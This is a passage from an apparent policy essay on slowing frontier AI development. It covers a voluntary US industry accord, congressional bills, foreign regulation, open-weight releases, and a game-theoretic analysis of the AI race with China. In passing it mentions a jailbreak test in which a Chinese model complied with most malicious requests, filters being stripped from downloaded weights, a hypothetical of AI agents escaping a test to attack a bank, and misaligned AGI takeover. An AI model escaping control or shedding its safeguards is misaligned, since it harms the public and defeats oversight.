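All of this is voluntary. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The accord's text acknowledges that laws may follow. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", whereas David Sacks, Trump's adviser, wrote that the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety.

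The accord doesn't limit the pace of development, so Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, could sign it even though he had publicly disagreed with slowing down that same month. Its minimum standards are internal, so two companies could both comply while taking very different amounts of care. An independent committee will have less influence at Meta, where Zuckerberg holds most of the votes, than at an ordinary company.

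But the accord does get rivals to take the same small steps by the same date. Meta and SpaceX have agreed to the same deadlines as OpenAI and Anthropic, though they have shown less interest in joint safety work. The signatories also promised to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. They can ask Andrew Ferguson, a vice chair of the task force and former FTC chair, what antitrust law lets them discuss at those meetings.

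### Three proposals in Congress

Members of Congress have made three major proposals to replace promises with law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). They differ in how early the government could act and how much it could demand.

| Proposal | What it would add | Main weakness |
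|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as revised by Representative Lori Trahan | Evaluations, with a power to block dangerous models | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff | Government approval before a company releases an advanced model | Approval comes after the company has trained the model |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Evaluators inside companies, liability for harm to third parties, and limits on how fast capabilities grow | Most of it would take 18 months to start |

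Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026 with two more members from each party, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reported that the bill as introduced required independent audits and transparency reports.

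It would also have overridden new state laws on auditing, incident reporting and risk disclosure for frontier models, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. Overriding state laws had been the most contentious part of an earlier draft, the Great American AI Act. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) considered that draft the best federal framework proposed so far, but thought it would do more harm than good because it overrode so many state laws. None of the three current proposals would override stronger state laws.

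Only the SAFE AI Act would let the government directly limit the pace of development, which is what companies are least able to legally agree on by themselves. But the bill has one Republican backer, and if Congress passed it in January 2027, most of it would take effect in mid-2028. If the trends behind Amodei's "country of geniuses in a datacenter" last another year or two, the systems that the limits were meant to slow down could already exist by then.

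Its rules on liability may matter as much as its limits. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that without liability for severe harm, a developer would face no consequences for neglecting its other duties, and that the hardest part is turning this principle into a workable legal standard. Bills that this Congress hasn't passed lapse in early January, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

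### Washington's changing position, and its allies

The U.S. government, which has the most power over the leading developers, has changed its position on AI several times this year. Bullock describes how the Trump administration spent months dismissing national security concerns about AI and trying to override state safety laws. In April, Anthropic announced its Mythos model, whose hacking ability was unprecedented. Officials began to take the danger seriously, and within two months the government was taking models off the market.

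In September, however, Washington didn't support the slowdown that Altman, Hassabis and Musk had just endorsed. Trump wrote that month, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). Two weeks later he signed the accord. A company that slowed down expecting the government to make its rivals do the same would be taking a considerable risk.

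American states have been more consistent. Amodei lists transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois that Anthropic supported. These laws require developers to disclose safety information, but not to slow down.

The European Union goes further. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can fine a company that breaks the rules for general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. The rules apply to any company that sells such a model in Europe, including Alibaba as well as OpenAI. In 2025, Meta refused to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice, which is meant to make it easier to comply with the Act. The rules are less useful for pacing because they mostly concern models that a company puts on the European market. If a developer kept its strongest model in California and used it to build the next one, the Commission would find it much harder to regulate.

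Britain wants to start with an international agreement. On 30 November, the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026), the UK Prime Minister's Office says Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use.

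The G20 is a sensible place to seek a compact, because both the United States and China belong to it. But it works by consensus and can't punish a member that breaks an agreement, so a compact would probably resemble the Seoul commitments more than a law. Burnham also indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026). Britain could therefore spend 2027 negotiating over developers it can't control while Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, remains free of binding British AI rules.

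Allied governments can disagree on AI. At the Paris summit in 2025, the United States and Britain refused to sign the final declaration, which France, Germany and China signed.

### How far behind are the Chinese developers?

The estimates given earlier range from about three months, for the best open-weight model, to Amodei's 6 to 12 months. They may not measure the same thing. The shorter figures compare publicly released models, but OpenAI and Anthropic have much stronger unreleased ones. Test scores can also overstate the ability of models trained to do well on the tests. The true gap at the frontier is therefore probably longer than three months, although Chinese companies may have unreleased models too.

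More Chinese companies are also near the frontier now. In early 2025, Amodei told ChinaTalk that three to five American companies could make frontier or near-frontier models and that one Chinese company, DeepSeek, had joined them. Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu now compete with DeepSeek. An agreement with China would have to bind all these companies, but at least the same government can give them all orders.

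American law affects Chinese developers mainly through hardware. The United States restricts sales to China of advanced chips and the machines that make them. Tarun Chhabra (2025), who works on national security policy at Anthropic, told the Senate that access to this hardware was the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. Export controls can slow Chinese developers but can't make them test their models or report accidents.

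### Why open weights weaken an American agreement

Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November. Once people had downloaded them, neither Moonshot nor any government could take them back. An order like the one that removed Anthropic's models for twenty days in June could not have removed a model already on thousands of private machines.

This limits what American companies can achieve by holding back. Suppose OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all agree not to release any model that can help an amateur make a particular biological weapon. If an open-weight model with that ability comes out three months later, the agreement has delayed public access by three months. Defenders could use that time to prepare, but they would need to know when it would end.

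Open weights also cost a careful developer sales, even if its American rivals keep to the agreement, because customers tired of waiting for the next Claude can switch to Kimi. Start-ups outside the agreement can build on Kimi too, without first training a comparable model.

Safeguards are also harder to keep in place. A company that runs its own model can filter requests and ban a user who seems to be planning an attack. Anyone who has the weights can remove the filters and retrain the model to stop refusing. Moonshot tried to deal with this by removing material about cyberattacks from the training data, so that the model would know less about them. This cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026). The previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth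 of the improvement, and the model it released was still much better at hacking than the last one.

The problem is smaller for automated AI research, which takes enormous computing power as well as a good model. Few people who download Kimi have that much computing power. So open weights undermine an agreement about misuse more than one about recursive self-improvement, at least for now.

### What China has said and done about safety

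Chinese companies have made promises similar to those made in Seoul. Seventeen of them, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, signed safety commitments drawn up by a Chinese industry alliance in December 2024. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models for dangerous behaviour and be more open about how they manage risk. In 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, published a detailed policy for frontier risks with the consultancy Concordia AI.

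It is harder to tell how well the companies keep these promises. In September 2025, CAISI tested DeepSeek's most secure model with a common jailbreak and found that it complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. CAISI belongs to a rival government, and the models are now old, but a gap that large is hard to explain by bias alone.

Since 2023, the Chinese government has required companies to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering many kinds of chatbot to the public. These checks mostly concern political content, but they let the state examine models before release, a power the American government is still debating. An official Chinese safety framework from 2025 also lists the loss of human control over AI among the risks to manage.

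China has also taken part in international efforts. It signed the declaration at the first AI safety summit, in Britain in 2023, and held official talks on AI with the United States in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. In 2025, China proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. Such proposals also serve China's interest in having more say over global rules, so they don't show that it would accept limits on its own developers.

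Scientists have gone further than governments. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, Chinese and Western researchers, including Turing Award winners Andrew Yao and Yoshua Bengio, agreed on several red lines. One was that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. This is close to what Amodei now wants from a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. But the scientists couldn't bind any company or government to these red lines.

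Before official talks planned for September 2026, the Center for American Progress, an American think tank, urged the two governments to discuss their shared worries about losing control of AI and to begin talking about the pace of development. It conceded that this might look like "a fool's errand" because the governments trusted each other so little, and it did not expect a treaty. It still saw signs of an opportunity, because recent incidents had made the danger easier to take seriously.

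After a Chinese state visit that month, the White House took steps to establish a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei applauded. If a swarm of American AI agents escaped from a test and attacked a Chinese bank, a quick call could stop Beijing from mistaking the accident for an act of war. Neither country has to slow down to benefit from the hotline, so it is more like companies sharing jailbreaks with each other than like an agreement on pace.

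### Would slowing down hand China the lead?

Many people in Washington think that whichever country reaches AGI first will gain irreversible dominance. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces part of the thinking behind the Biden administration's chip controls to this belief. In 2024, a congressional commission on China recommended that the government fund a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. On this view, American companies that slow down together are giving up a lead that the US could never regain.

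Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum divide this argument into four assumptions:

- Someone can build AGI soon.
- A country that controls AGI while its rivals don't will gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate everyone else.
- A country's security and prosperity depend on who gets that advantage.
- A rival is already racing, or probably will.

Even if all four are true, they argue, a race brings five dangers. A misaligned AGI could take over, or its owners could use it to rule the world. A country that expected to lose might start a war. Rapid change could cause institutions to break down one after another, and competition could lead people to gradually hand over control to AI. The dangers rest on different assumptions, so someone who dismisses one still has to address the others. If each had an independent 3% chance of happening in a race, the chance of at least one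 would be about 14%.

In the version of the game that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum attribute to supporters of racing, each country gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do, while a country that races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. Each country therefore does better by racing, whatever the other does. Now suppose that racing also endangers the country that does it, lowering its payoff by 1.5. Racing alone is then worth 2.5, less than the 3 from mutual restraint, but racing when the rival races is worth 0.5, still more than the 0 from holding back. This turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, and a country should hold back if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do so.

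A lot depends on whether China is racing. Rendall and colleagues think it isn't yet determined to reach superintelligence. They warn that an American sprint could change that, since each country would see the other's speed as a reason to go faster. Paul Triolo makes a related criticism in *A Costly Illusion of Control*, published in The Cairo Review, objecting to treating the competition as one that only one side can win.

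These are reasonable arguments, but they depend on judgements about Beijing's intentions that outsiders can't easily check. Rendall and colleagues themselves point out that AI, unlike planes or missiles, is hard to count. Chinese companies are also close behind American ones, whatever their government intends. If Moonshot kept up its present pace for purely commercial reasons, it could overtake an American industry that had stopped.

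Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's doubts about total domination may be more useful for deciding on a slowdown. In June, Amodei compared a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. Even if he is right, falling three months behind wouldn't necessarily be a disaster. It might be if the leader's AI was improving itself so fast that a three-month lead soon became equivalent to a three-year one, but a slowdown would be meant to prevent such rapid self-improvement.

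### Amodei's version of the dilemma

Amodei accepts much of the case on both sides. In September, he argued that coordination could buy time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". Two months later, he wrote that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", partly because he feared AI could make repression permanent.

The proposed solution is to pursue coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". Democracies would share chips and chipmaking equipment with each other and with other countries that met their standards, and deny them to adversaries. If the controls work, they lengthen the American lead, which gives American companies more time to be careful. They might also give China a reason to negotiate.

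They could equally persuade Beijing that "pacing" is a way to lock in an American advantage. Anthropic argues that democracies mainly need to avoid squandering their lead in computing power, and a Chinese official could easily see a proposed slowdown as a way to protect that lead. Anthropic also bars companies under majority Chinese ownership from using its models, wherever they operate, as Chhabra told the Senate. Moonshot and Anthropic therefore couldn't run a joint evaluation like the one in 2025 without an exception to that rule.

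If the controls are fixed, the United States also has less to bargain with. In the pact that Stafford and Trager describe, the leader shares some technology in return for the laggard's restraint. Chips are the most obvious thing the United States could offer, and Amodei wants to withhold them. Even without that offer, China might still agree to limits because it also fears losing control of AI.

Lifland and colleagues want the pause to come before the negotiations, partly to "signal seriousness to China". A pause would be a more convincing signal than an essay because it requires a sacrifice, but it would also use up the lead during the talks.

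### How long a lead would be enough?

Suppose American companies are *L* months ahead, and Chinese companies keep moving at their present speed. If the Americans stop completely, the Chinese catch up after *L* months. If the Americans go at half speed, the Chinese catch up after 2*L* months, but the Americans make *L* months of progress in that time, so their work is again delayed by *L* months. However much they slow down, American companies can delay their work by at most *L* months before they lose the lead.

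This is too pessimistic if Chinese companies depend on American ones. They learn from published American research, and American developers accuse some of them of distilling American models, so they would probably slow down somewhat if the American developers did. Suppose they slow down by 40% as much as the Americans do. A lead of *L* months then allows a delay of *L*/0.6, or about 1.7 times *L*. The 40% is only an illustration, since nobody has measured the real figure.

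| Delay that American companies want | Lead needed if Chinese companies keep their speed | Lead needed if they lose 40% of the speed Americans give up |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 months | About 2 months |
| 1 year | 1 year | About 7 months |
| 2 years | 2 years | About 14 months |
| 5 years | 5 years | 3 years |

These leads would leave the two sides level at the end, so a government that wanted to finish six months ahead would have to add six months to each lead.

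A lead of about three months allows a delay of three to five months. That is enough for a short pause after a failed safety test, but it might not be enough for Amodei's 60 to 90-day waiting periods, which could add up to about five months. A lead of 6 to 12 months could allow American companies a delay of 6 to 20 months. The extra year or two that Amodei hopes for is therefore possible only near the top of that range, and it would leave little or no lead at the end. No current estimate allows the many years that Lifland and colleagues think safety needs.

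If AI lets Anthropic do six months of research in three, a Chinese company still working at the old speed would need six months to match it, so a three-month lead would be worth twice as much. But Chinese companies can also speed up their research with AI, including any American model whose weights they steal. Theft could end the lead immediately, so better security might gain American companies more time than a slightly longer head start.

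If China slowed down by the same amount as the United States, the gap between them would stay roughly the same, and the length of the American lead would no longer limit how long the slowdown could last.
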